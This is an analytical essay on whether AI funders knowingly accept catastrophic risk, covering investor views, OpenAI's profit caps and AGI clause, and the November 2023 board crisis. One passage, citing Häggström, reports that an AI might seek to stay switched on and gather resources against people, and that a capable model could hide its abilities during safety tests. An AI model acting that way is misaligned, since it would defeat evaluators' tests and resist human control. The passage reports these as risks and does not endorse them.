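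Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the financial firm Siebert, thought it "telling" that Anthropic's own founder had put odds on endangering humanity. But he worried far more about an operational or security failure like that of CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a large part of its market value after releasing a faulty software update. The investor Paul Kedrosky said opinions were "all over the map". Some investors feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic, which would shrink their own stakes.

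Axios concluded that investors can do little about the end of civilisation because existential risk is "hard to hedge". Investors who can't hedge the risk can still refuse to fund the developer, or ask what it is doing about the risk. Axios quoted only four people, none of whom spoke for the strategic funders that had put billions into developers. Their answers are consistent with prices and annual reports, which also show little sign of concern about catastrophe.

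### Funders who think the danger is overblown

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has dismissed catastrophic risk most bluntly. In September 2026 he said there was a "0% chance" that AI would end the world by 2030 (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*). He called such predictions irresponsible and unscientific in the interview reported in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026). *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that he also suspected the AI leaders who made them of "ulterior reasons". Yet Nvidia had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, whose chief executive is among the best known of those leaders. Nvidia also took part in Anthropic's private share sale two months after Huang spoke.

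If Huang is sincere, Nvidia has not knowingly accepted a catastrophic risk, at least through him. But his certainty is hard to defend, because nobody can show that the chance of an unprecedented event is exactly zero. He also attached his figure to a date less than five years away, while Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% has no deadline, so both men could be right about 2030 and still disagree completely about 2040. Huang sells the chips that developers need, which gives him at least as strong a motive to play the danger down as Amodei has to play it up.

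Other large funders have expressed similar views. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord that enslaves or kills everyone was "overhyped". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, was less dismissive, saying in a television interview in April 2023 that the downside of AI was that humanity might at some point lose control of it. Google had already invested in Anthropic by then, and it has since committed tens of billions of dollars more. Pichai gave no probability, so we can't tell whether he thought the danger was serious or merely conceivable.

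The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm has invested in xAI, is one of the few funders to have argued the point at length. In a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", because AI is not a living thing with drives shaped by evolution. Most of the people he disagrees with don't assume that AI is alive or has evolved drives. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) summarises their reasoning in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. A highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. Staying switched on and acquiring resources would usually help the system achieve it, and people might get in the way. He adds that developers have already seen misaligned behaviour in their models despite efforts to remove it.

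### Funders who take the danger seriously

A few funders have invested because they were worried about AI's risks. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has long funded AI safety research. He led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, took part. Both wanted a developer that put safety first. Tallinn had earlier invested in DeepMind in the hope of influencing it, but in 2023 he told the news site Semafor that he doubted this had worked. He welcomed Anthropic's focus on safety but worried that it was one more company building the technology.

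Moskovitz's money also paid for one of the few known deals that gave a funder a say over safety. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded by Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, promised OpenAI $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's leader, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board to help shape its approach to safety and governance. The money was a gift, so Open Philanthropy did not stand to profit from it. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT and received most of Microsoft's money.

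Musk is the clearest case of a funder knowingly accepting catastrophic risk. He has put the chance that AI ends humanity at about 10% to 20%, and he founded and financed xAI anyway. In June 2025 he said he had put off working on AI because he did not want to make *Terminator* real, until he realised that it was happening with or without him. "I'd rather be a participant," he said. He thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not, because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him at length.

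The supplement also retells an argument between Musk and Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Musk said machines would destroy humanity. Page thought different kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win, and he called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans. Page ran Google when it bought DeepMind in 2014. If he meant it, he did not think the loss of humanity needed justifying. But an account of a heated private conversation is poor evidence of why Google's directors approved the purchase.

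Masayoshi Son, the founder of SoftBank, expects AI to become 10,000 times as intelligent as people and told his shareholders in 2024 that he was born to bring this about. SoftBank has since become one of OpenAI's largest funders. Son shares Musk's belief in the power of the technology but, unlike Musk, expects it to turn out well.

GeekWire reported that Microsoft formed a team under Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, to build what it calls "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced AI that stays under human control. In December 2025 Suleyman told Bloomberg that Microsoft would not keep developing a system that might escape that control. Microsoft would have to judge for itself whether a system posed that risk, perhaps after spending billions on it. The promise also covers only what Microsoft builds, not the systems of OpenAI or Anthropic, in which it owns shares.

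### Is it better to fund a careful developer?

Anthropic's founders have long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, the world is safer with cautious developers at the frontier. Such developers can study the most capable models, show rivals what good safeguards look like, and speak to governments with authority. A funder who accepts this argument can believe that AI is dangerous and still feel justified in investing.

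Some evidence supports the argument, because rivals adopted policies similar to Anthropic's. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied its safeguards to tests of how dangerous its models were. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google followed in May 2024. Häggström doubts that these policies are worth much, because testing can't cover everything users will try, and a clever enough model could hide its abilities during the tests. The testers also have to run the model before they know whether it is safe to run.

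The main objection to funding a careful developer is that another well-funded competitor makes everyone hurry. To use invented figures, suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if only careless developers exist, and a careful developer would halve that chance if it took the lead, which it has an even chance of doing. Funding it lowers the overall chance to 15%. But if the extra competition leads every developer to cut corners, and this raises the danger by a third, the chance returns to 20%. Any larger increase would make the investment harmful. Nobody has measured how much a careful leader would reduce the danger or how much extra competition would raise it.

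History gives the objection some weight. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders set out to create superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity. OpenAI's founders had similar ideals but did not trust DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic, and later xAI, did not trust OpenAI. Each group thought it would develop AI more safely than the others, and the result was four competitors. A funder who backs the developer that seems careful today may also be creating another competitor, which the next group of worried researchers will leave.

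A funder's pressure can also make a careful developer less careful. Mira Murati, then a senior executive at OpenAI, testified that Altman told her in 2022 that the company had to reach a $100 million revenue target to keep Microsoft's investment coming. OpenAI expanded its sales team in response. According to her notes from the time, people inside the company mentioned that goal more than any other that year. Nothing in her account suggests that Microsoft asked OpenAI to weaken a safeguard, but the target would have made it harder for a developer to delay a product.

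The argument works best for someone like Tallinn, who chose a particular developer because of its attitude to safety. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have all funded both Anthropic and OpenAI. They could claim that both are careful, or that each pressures the other to behave responsibly, but they can't easily claim to have picked the safest developer.

### "Someone else will do it anyway"

Musk's remark about being a participant is an example of another common defence, that refusing to invest would change nothing. If another funder is certain to step in, refusing does not lower the risk of extinction, so the financial reason to invest is the same however high that risk is. But Microsoft's own records suggest that it was not so easy to replace in 2019. Scott warned the board that Microsoft would lose time without OpenAI. Bill Gates, the company's co-founder, preferred that Microsoft build its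 own AI, according to Nadella's deposition. If Gates had prevailed, Microsoft would probably have kept working on AI, but more slowly, and OpenAI would have had to look elsewhere for $1 billion.

Some funders name the rival they feared would build powerful AI first. Fortune (2026) reported from the trial that the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla backed OpenAI for reasons that were "less financial than geopolitical". Google already had formidable AI, and the Chinese company Baidu had opened an office near Google's headquarters and was recruiting engineers. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that researchers who say China would otherwise get there first are making an excuse after the fact, since they didn't say this when OpenAI began. If Khosla's recollection is accurate, at least one early investor was already thinking about China.

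Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that someone who sincerely feared a catastrophe from either side would at least propose a treaty. Häggström similarly argues that China's leaders are unlikely to be keener than America's to destroy the world. He compares developers who say "if we don't do it, then someone else will" to people who overuse a common resource because their neighbours do, and writes that "an explanation for a behavior is not automatically an excuse for it". A funder who truly feels trapped in this way should want a rule that binds everyone. Campaigning for one would cost far less than giving up the investment, so it is a reasonable test of the funder's sincerity.

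### Are the warnings marketing?

A funder could also say that it disbelieved the warnings because developers were using them to sell. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that AI companies draw attention to future harm so that existing problems, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small and only the developers seem competent to control their creations. He contrasts this with tobacco companies, which defended themselves in the 1950s by calling for more research into the harm cigarettes did. He also points out that Musk and other executives called in March 2023 for a pause in developing new language models, but then did not pause.

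Warnings have been useful to some developers, and not only as publicity before a share sale. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think the danger is real, suspect that around 2015 some executives raised tens of millions of dollars by calling AI a threat to the world, and that their funders believed this more sincerely than the executives did. If so, the usual accusation gets the roles of funder and founder backwards.

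As a general explanation, though, marketing does not fit the facts well. Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, before OpenAI existed. Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft profit from AI as much as anyone, so we would expect them to encourage fear of extinction if it helped to sell AI. But Huang, Bezos and Nadella have all dismissed that fear. Altman's public statements became more cheerful as OpenAI grew and needed more capital.

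A warning can also be true even if it benefits the person who gives it. The theory that the warnings are marketing gives a funder a reason to discount what Amodei and Altman say. It doesn't apply to Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. A funder who dismisses the danger as hype should have looked at what people who aren't selling AI think of it.

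### When not asking counts as accepting

Strictly speaking, a funder knowingly accepts a catastrophic risk only if it believes the risk exists. A funder can therefore avoid the charge by never thinking about the risk, which seems too easy a defense.

The law partly answers whether funders knowingly accept catastrophic risk. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, American courts treat someone as knowing a fact if that person believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. The Supreme Court set out these two conditions in 2011 in *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a patent case, and stressed that carelessness is not enough. Few funders would meet both conditions. The subject never came up among Sarma's investors, so they did not refuse to look at evidence of a danger they suspected. The court was also writing about facts that already exist, such as whether a suitcase contains drugs,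 whereas nobody can look up whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship. He doubts that it is safe, but talks himself out of his doubts by recalling how many voyages it has survived. He watches it leave with a clear conscience, and collects the insurance money when it sinks with everyone aboard. Clifford thought him guilty of their deaths even though his belief was sincere, because "he had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford added that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

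The shipowner's position was much like a funder's. He stood to gain money while other people bore the danger, and insurance capped his loss, as limited liability caps a shareholder's. By Clifford's standard, Huang's sincerity is not enough to justify his estimate of 0%, and we would need to know what inquiries he made before reaching it. Unlike a funder, though, the shipowner could have paid for an inspection that would have given a clear answer. No inspection of AI can yet do that, and well-informed people still disagree about the risk after years of study.

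The more a funder invests, and the more easily it can find out, the more it should ask. Someone who buys ten shares of Anthropic can do little more than read the prospectus. According to Luciano-Adams, Microsoft's 2023 agreement let it place 20 engineers inside OpenAI, and Nadella acknowledged that this made one in ten of OpenAI's engineers a Microsoft employee. A company with that much access can't plausibly claim it had no way to ask.

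Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many AI executives accept the arguments for danger without expecting anything to happen, much as people know that they will die but give it little thought. In 2015, Altman said that AI would probably end the world, but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody would say this if they had pictured it happening to their own friends. They admit that they are guessing at other people's psychology. If they are right, funders who are asked whether they believe the arguments will often honestly say yes and still invest.

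### Accepting a risk for other people

What funders believed matters less if nobody had the right to take the risk. Häggström begins with a family in a taxi whose driver offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane family would refuse. AI offers far more than five minutes, but it endangers eight billion people instead of four, and nobody knows the odds. Unlike the driver, the people taking this risk have not asked those they endanger.

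Häggström does not demand zero risk, since even crossing a street has some tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in disaster. He discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in return for advanced AI. Aaronson sets his own at 2%, because he hopes that AI will protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström says only that his is far below the present risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages.

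Such a threshold is easy to misuse by applying it to each model separately. If every new model had a 2% chance of causing extinction and developers treated each release as acceptable, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. The same problem applies to funding, because dozens of funders finance several developers over many rounds, and a risk that looks tolerable in one deal may not be tolerable in total. If even one funder's money raised the chance of extinction by one in a million, the expected number of deaths would rise by 8,000. Häggström gives such figures serious weight but won't rely on them alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions.

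Yudkowsky and Soares note that engineers generally design a bridge so that its chance of serious structural failure over 50 years is below one in 100,000. The lower end of Amodei's estimate is 10,000 times that limit. A defender of AI could object that bridge engineers have centuries of experience and precise measurements, whereas Amodei's figure is a guess. Yudkowsky and Soares think this makes things worse, because a guess can be too low as easily as too high, and no authority would open a bridge whose designer could only guess at its risk of failure.

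Häggström agrees that giving everyone a veto would stop any large project. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has pointed out that anything weaker "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" and so isn't informed consent. Häggström proposes collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He wrote in August 2025 that no such election had taken place. In his view, developers and their funders were committing an injustice even if everything turned out well, because they were about to transform everyone's work and society without permission.

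The best reply is that delay also harms people who have not consented to it. If AI would cure diseases, some patients will die because it arrives late, and Andreessen calls such deaths a form of murder. In Jones's model, longer lives also justify accepting much more risk. But a catastrophe would kill these patients too, so their interests are a reason to ask the public before proceeding. A society that waits too long can also still change its mind, which is impossible after extinction.

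Funders can say that they already have a kind of collective consent, because elected governments know about the warnings and have not banned frontier AI. This defence is reasonable for an investor who would accept stricter limits if voters wanted them, but weaker for one who opposes such limits. In the same interview in which he put the danger at zero, Huang urged governments to rely on existing laws instead of passing new ones for AI.

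## Limits on what investors could earn from OpenAI: the profit cap and the AGI clause

One way to discourage funders from backing a dangerous project is to limit what they can gain from it. From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI capped each investor's return and promised everything above the cap to the charity that controlled the company. A separate clause in its contract with Microsoft was meant to prevent Microsoft from getting artificial general intelligence (AGI).

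### How the caps worked

OpenAI began as a charity, which cannot sell shares. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit partnership under the charity's control to raise billions of dollars for computing. It called the partnership a "capped-profit" company and limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment (OpenAI, 2019). TechCrunch calculated that someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each investor and expected later investors to accept lower caps as the company made progress.

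They did. A filing by Elon Musk's lawyers, quoted by Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, gives the caps on Microsoft's investments:

| Microsoft's investment | Cap | Most it could earn |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion in 2019 | 20 times | $20 billion |
| $2 billion in 2021 | 6 times | $12 billion |
| $10 billion in 2023 | 6 times | $60 billion |
| $13 billion in total | About 7 times | $92 billion |

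The total matches the $92 billion in the memo to Microsoft's board. Kahn (2023), in *Who's getting the better deal in Microsoft's $10 billion tie-up*, added the original $13 billion, which would make $105 billion. An online post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, argues that "capped-profit company" was a misleading name for OpenAI, which was really a company that tended to negotiate caps with its investors.

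Investors would have been paid in a fixed order. According to documents seen by Fortune (2023), a group called "first close partners", probably early investors, would recover their investment first. Microsoft would then take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, and 49% until it reached its cap, when its shares would pass to the charity. According to Musk's lawyers, the charity would get only 2% of profits until OpenAI had paid all its outside investors in full, and all the profits after that.

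Estimates vary of how much OpenAI would have to pay out first. In November 2018, before the partnership existed, Microsoft's Kevin Scott told Satya Nadella that returns would be capped at $500 billion. Musk's lawyers put the outside investors' claims under the 2023 terms at $261 billion. Luciano-Adams reported that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, put all the capped claims at $275 billion. His total included $6.08 billion for the charity, 100 times the $60.8 million value OpenAI had put on the technology the charity contributed.

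If OpenAI eventually paid out $100 billion under these terms, Microsoft would get about $54 billion, made up of $13 billion of the first $17.3 billion and 49% of the remaining $82.7 billion. The charity would get about $2 billion. The table compares this with two larger payouts. It uses Schizer's total, includes Microsoft's $13 billion in its $92 billion, and leaves out the small sums owed to the first partners.

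| Total paid out | Microsoft | Other investors and employees | Charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $54 billion | $44 billion | $2 billion |
| $275 billion | $92 billion | $177 billion | $6 billion |
| $1 trillion | $92 billion | $177 billion | $731 billion |

The charity would therefore have received very little from a moderately successful OpenAI and most of the money from an enormously successful one.

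In July 2019, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said the profit cap was larger than 90% of public companies. She was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", according to GeekWire, and expected Microsoft to make far more by selling computing to OpenAI. Musk's lawyers say that OpenAI left the 20-fold cap out of its public announcement at Microsoft's request.

### A cap that grew by 20% a year

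The 2023 agreement also raised Microsoft's cap by 20% a year from 2025. After n increases, the cap in billions of dollars would be

92 × 1.2ⁿ

Growing at 20% a year, the cap would double in roughly four years, to $191 billion, and reach about $570 billion after ten. Luciano-Adams reported that the agreement also adjusted the cap for inflation.

If the increase applied to whatever OpenAI had not yet paid, OpenAI would have had to pay Microsoft $18.4 billion in the first year to stop the balance from growing. Under the payment order above, OpenAI would have needed a profit of about $28 billion to do that. In 2025 its costs exceeded its revenue by about $21 billion. Schizer testified that the increases would come out of what was left for the charity, so the longer OpenAI took to become profitable, the less the charity could expect.

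Raising the cap by 20% a year may have had one advantage for safety. An investor with a fixed cap wants to reach it quickly, because $92 billion next year is worth more than $92 billion in 20 years. A growing cap compensates the investor for waiting, so it gives less reason to hurry. But 20% a year is generous compensation, at about twice the long-run return on American shares.

### The AGI clause

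Besides the caps on its returns, Microsoft faced a limit on its access to OpenAI's technology under the AGI clause. In 2019 Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology "short of A.G.I." Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology, and would refuse if a licence conflicted with its mission. If OpenAI built AGI, its charity could decide what to do with it without having to license it to Microsoft, its largest funder. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine imagined that OpenAI's board would then pay investors their capped return, say "bye" and go back to working for humanity.

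The 2019 contract, which became public during Musk's lawsuit, defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). People could easily disagree about whether a system met this definition, and OpenAI alone had the right to decide. Fortune noted that this gave OpenAI leverage over Microsoft, which reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

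The 2023 agreement reportedly introduced a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. The Information reported this in December 2024, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026).

The financial test undermined the clause's original purpose. OpenAI had told investors that its mission came before their returns, but under this test Microsoft would keep its access until OpenAI had a system that could generate enough profit to pay those investors in full. Profit is also a poor measure of danger, since a model that could help someone design a pathogen might earn far less than $100 billion.

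In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could no longer declare AGI alone, and that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. A declaration would also matter less than before, because Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models. It would lose its exclusivity, its share of revenue and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though that access was due to end by 2030 anyway. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* said it was unclear how the panel would work or which definition of AGI it would use.

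When OpenAI announced new funding and partners in February 2026, it and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that their deal had not changed. Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved remained the same, but did not give the definition.

Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and ended Microsoft's exclusivity entirely. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. The companies did not mention the panel in their April announcement, so a verified declaration of AGI might still end Microsoft's access to research methods early, but it would have no other known effect.

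The April terms set a new limit on the total revenue that OpenAI must share with Microsoft. The Information put the limit at $38 billion, according to GeekWire. OpenAI reportedly shares 20% of its revenue, so it would reach the limit after sales of $190 billion. Unlike the old profit cap, this limit benefits all of OpenAI's shareholders, and the charity gains only in proportion to its stake.

OpenAI never used the AGI clause, and the companies weakened it well before anyone had to decide whether AGI existed. It was one of the few known terms in these deals that would have taken something away from a funder because the technology had become too powerful.

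### Why OpenAI removed the caps

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its investors' capped claims with ordinary shares, which have no maximum return. Investors had pushed for this. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reports that those who put in $6.6 billion in 2024 could demand their money back with 9% interest if OpenAI did not change its structure within two years. A later funding round led by SoftBank also depended on the change, GeekWire reported. Microsoft also had to approve the change, because it had contributed 85% of the partnership's capital under the 2019 agreement and could block major decisions.

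OpenAI argued that it could not otherwise raise the money it needed. By then it had committed to spend $1.4 trillion on infrastructure, according to Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025). This was more than 100 times what Microsoft had invested by 2023. Bret Taylor, the charity's chairman, testified that the new company "can attract a broad range of investment", which he thought made the mission more likely to succeed.

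The argument is strongest for early investors. If an investor thinks a company has a one-in-ten chance of success and expects nothing if it fails, a cap below ten times the investment means an expected loss. OpenAI probably could not have raised much in 2019 with a cap of two or three times the investment.

The cap mattered less to investors who arrived late. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March 2026, so a buyer in that round could earn six times its money only if the company came to be worth more than $5 trillion. A six-fold cap would therefore have cost most buyers little. They may have objected more to being paid after earlier investors, or to owning a complicated claim that would be hard to sell on a stock market. Ordinary shares solved both problems and made a public listing easier.

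Altman gave another reason in a May 2025 letter to employees. He wrote that the capped structure had made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many successful AGI companies. If he was right that competition would limit profits, the charity was giving up little. But then the caps would have cost investors little too, so they would have had less reason to insist on removing them.

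### What the charity gave up

The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to all profits above the caps. In return, it received 26% of the new company and a warrant, which is a right to more shares if OpenAI reaches a certain valuation. Transformer noted that OpenAI had not said how many shares the warrant covers.

Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have left the charity with more than half of the shares. He thought the charity's claim would pay trillions if AGI went well, so the charity "shouldn't sell it cheap". Such a claim is very hard to value. A year earlier, experts could not tell Transformer whether the charity was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion.

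The two arrangements can be roughly compared using the earlier example, in which $269 billion of capped claims came ahead of the charity's. The charity would do equally well under either if OpenAI paid out about $363 billion in total, and the new 26% stake is better only if the total is lower. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the charity would get $260 billion under the new terms, compared with $731 billion under the old ones.

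If OpenAI had kept the old terms and all investors' caps had risen by 20% four times, by about 2028, the break-even point would have been about $754 billion. So even with the caps in place, the yearly increases would have taken much of the charity's potential gain. This comparison leaves out the warrant, the claims of investors who joined after 2023, and any new shares that reduce the charity's 26% stake.

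The new arrangement clearly helps the charity, which no longer needs OpenAI to become extremely profitable before it gets much money. The charity's stake was approaching $200 billion by the time of the trial, according to testimony that Luciano-Adams reported. Microsoft also gained, since the stake it received in October 2025 was worth $135 billion, more than the original $92 billion cap.

No court has decided whether the exchange was fair. The jury in Musk's case found that he had sued too late and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the restructuring on conditions that mostly concern control and safety. Jill Horwitz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, had warned in 2024 that "the law has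 a way of getting weak" when such large sums are involved.

### Whether a cap makes investors more careful

A profit cap lowers an investor's payoff from success, which is V in the break-even formula, but the investor's loss in a catastrophe is still the sum it invested.

Suppose Microsoft thought that, barring a catastrophe, success and failure were equally likely, and that success would pay $1 trillion without a cap. Its $13 billion investment would break even on average at a 97% chance of catastrophe. Capping the payoff at $92 billion lowers that threshold to 72%, which is still far too high for the risk of catastrophe to influence the decision. For a 10% chance of catastrophe to deter Microsoft, the cap would have to be about $29 billion, or 2.2 times its investment. With a cap below twice its investment, Microsoft would expect to lose money even if AI were perfectly safe. Only a narrow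 range of caps would therefore make an investor care about catastrophe without driving it away altogether.

A cap could have more effect on the strategy an investor wants the developer to follow. For example, a cautious plan might have a 60% chance of earning the investor $100 billion, and a reckless one a 20% chance of earning it $1 trillion. Without a cap, the reckless plan is worth $200 billion on average and the cautious plan $60 billion. With a $92 billion cap, the reckless plan is worth about $18 billion and the cautious plan about $55 billion, so the investor would prefer the cautious plan.

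A profit cap discourages dangerous choices only if the danger comes from pursuing extreme profits. If a developer could raise its chance of success from 50% to 60% by skipping safety tests, an investor with a $92 billion cap would still gain about $9 billion on average from skipping them. Competition between AI developers looks more like this example, because each fears losing customers to a rival that releases a model first.

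The cap also did not limit Microsoft's other income from OpenAI. In 2025, when OpenAI had no profits to share, it paid Microsoft about $17 billion, mostly for computing. Microsoft could therefore gain from OpenAI's rapid growth regardless of the cap, as Hood had expected.

There is little sign that the caps made Microsoft patient while they were in force. According to Musk's lawyers, Microsoft's board approved $2 billion in 2019, but the company invested only $1 billion at first, hoping the smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize". Former employees told Kahn that even this first investment made OpenAI concentrate more on products. When Altman asked Nadella in January 2023 when to start charging for ChatGPT, Nadella replied that "sooner is best". It is impossible to know whether Microsoft would have pushed harder without a cap.

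The caps also shifted the incentive to pursue extreme profits to the charity, which controlled the company and was entitled to everything above the caps. A charity with a public mission may resist that temptation better than an investor would, and it could spend the money on people who had borne the risk without being asked. But a cap compensates the public only if AI succeeds, because a catastrophe would leave no excess profits to share with the victims.

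In its 2019 plan, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that would make it hard to prioritise safety. Investors had signed agreements that put the mission first, which would have made such a merger easier to defend.

### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made a related proposal for the whole industry. AI developers would promise in advance to give away part of any profits so large that a company could earn them only through a transformative breakthrough in AI, such as profits above 1% of the world's economic output.

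Currently, 1% of world output is roughly $1.2 trillion a year, about ten times what Apple earns. Suppose a developer committed to give away 20% of its profits above that level, and then made a profit of $2 trillion in a year. It would give away $160 billion and keep $1.84 trillion. Under OpenAI's original caps, investors who had reached their maximum return would have received nothing more, however much the company earned.

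A windfall clause takes only a little of a company's profits, and only when they are extremely high, so it would interfere less with raising money than a profit cap, but would also do even less to change an investor's appetite for risk. A company that thinks such profits are unlikely loses almost nothing by signing, and if every developer signed, none would be at a disadvantage. The clause's main purpose is to share the gains. It might slightly reduce the pressure to race if developers knew they would receive some of the winner's profits even if they lost, but the winner would still keep most of them.

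A windfall clause would also have to last until the profits arrived, which is when shareholders would have the strongest reason to abandon it. OpenAI warned in 2019 that it might update its structure "as the world changes", and six years later it removed all its profit caps, before any investor had reached one. Someone outside the company would therefore need the legal right and the determination to enforce a windfall clause.

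## A charity in control of OpenAI, and three tests of that control

OpenAI's profit caps ended because the charity that controlled the company agreed to give them up. Any limit on OpenAI's investors depends on the charity's directors to enforce it. Their control has been seriously tested three times: when they fired Sam Altman in November 2023, when investors wanted a new corporate structure in 2025, and when OpenAI lost control of some of its own models in 2026.

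### The original design

The charity, registered in Delaware, fully controlled the for-profit partnership it set up in 2019. Its directors could dismiss the chief executive, refuse to release a model or turn down an investment. They owed their duty to OpenAI's mission and had no duty to make money for investors. OpenAI announced in 2019 that only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and that those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

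Investors had no seats on the board. Fortune (2026) explained that when a charity owns a business, investors can share the profits but usually can't join or elect the charity's board, because they would have a conflict of interest. Microsoft never used its right to appoint one director. The directors chose new directors themselves, so no investor could outvote or replace them.

This design gave the directors nearly all the legal power but few other means of control. Microsoft owned the supercomputers, and the employees knew how to build the models. Many employees also held stakes in the partnership, so they had a reason to want the business to grow.

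### November 2023: five days without Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the charity's six directors dismissed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They said he had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with them, but gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman, a co-founder, as the board's chair, and he resigned the same day.

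Over the weekend, Microsoft and venture capital firms such as Thrive Capital pressed the directors to bring Altman back. Some investors looked into suing, but they had signed agreements that put the mission ahead of their returns. Employees also had money at stake, because Thrive was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale might not happen without Altman.

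Talks failed on Sunday, and the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Hours later, Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. On Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

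The threat was credible because Microsoft had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI. Microsoft estimated that hiring them would cost about $25 billion, GeekWire reported from documents in Musk's lawsuit. That was nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI but only slightly more than its profit for the previous quarter, so it could have afforded the plan.

The directors gave in late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft had no vote on the new directors, but Nadella suggested candidates, and he and his colleagues texted Altman their opinions of others.

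### Why the directors fired Altman

The directors' reasons came out slowly. Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that the board's members had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

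One of the complaints involved the Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. The journalist Keach Hagey (2025) recounts in *The Optimist* that Altman told the directors the safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. An employee also told a director that Microsoft had tested the model in India without the safety board's approval.

A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the dismissal reached a different conclusion. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. OpenAI did not publish the full review.

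These accounts are compatible. The directors thought they could not oversee a chief executive whose word they could not trust, and they relied on his word about safety, among other matters. They did not claim that a particular model was about to cause a disaster. But they explained their concern so poorly at the time that employees had little reason to take their side.

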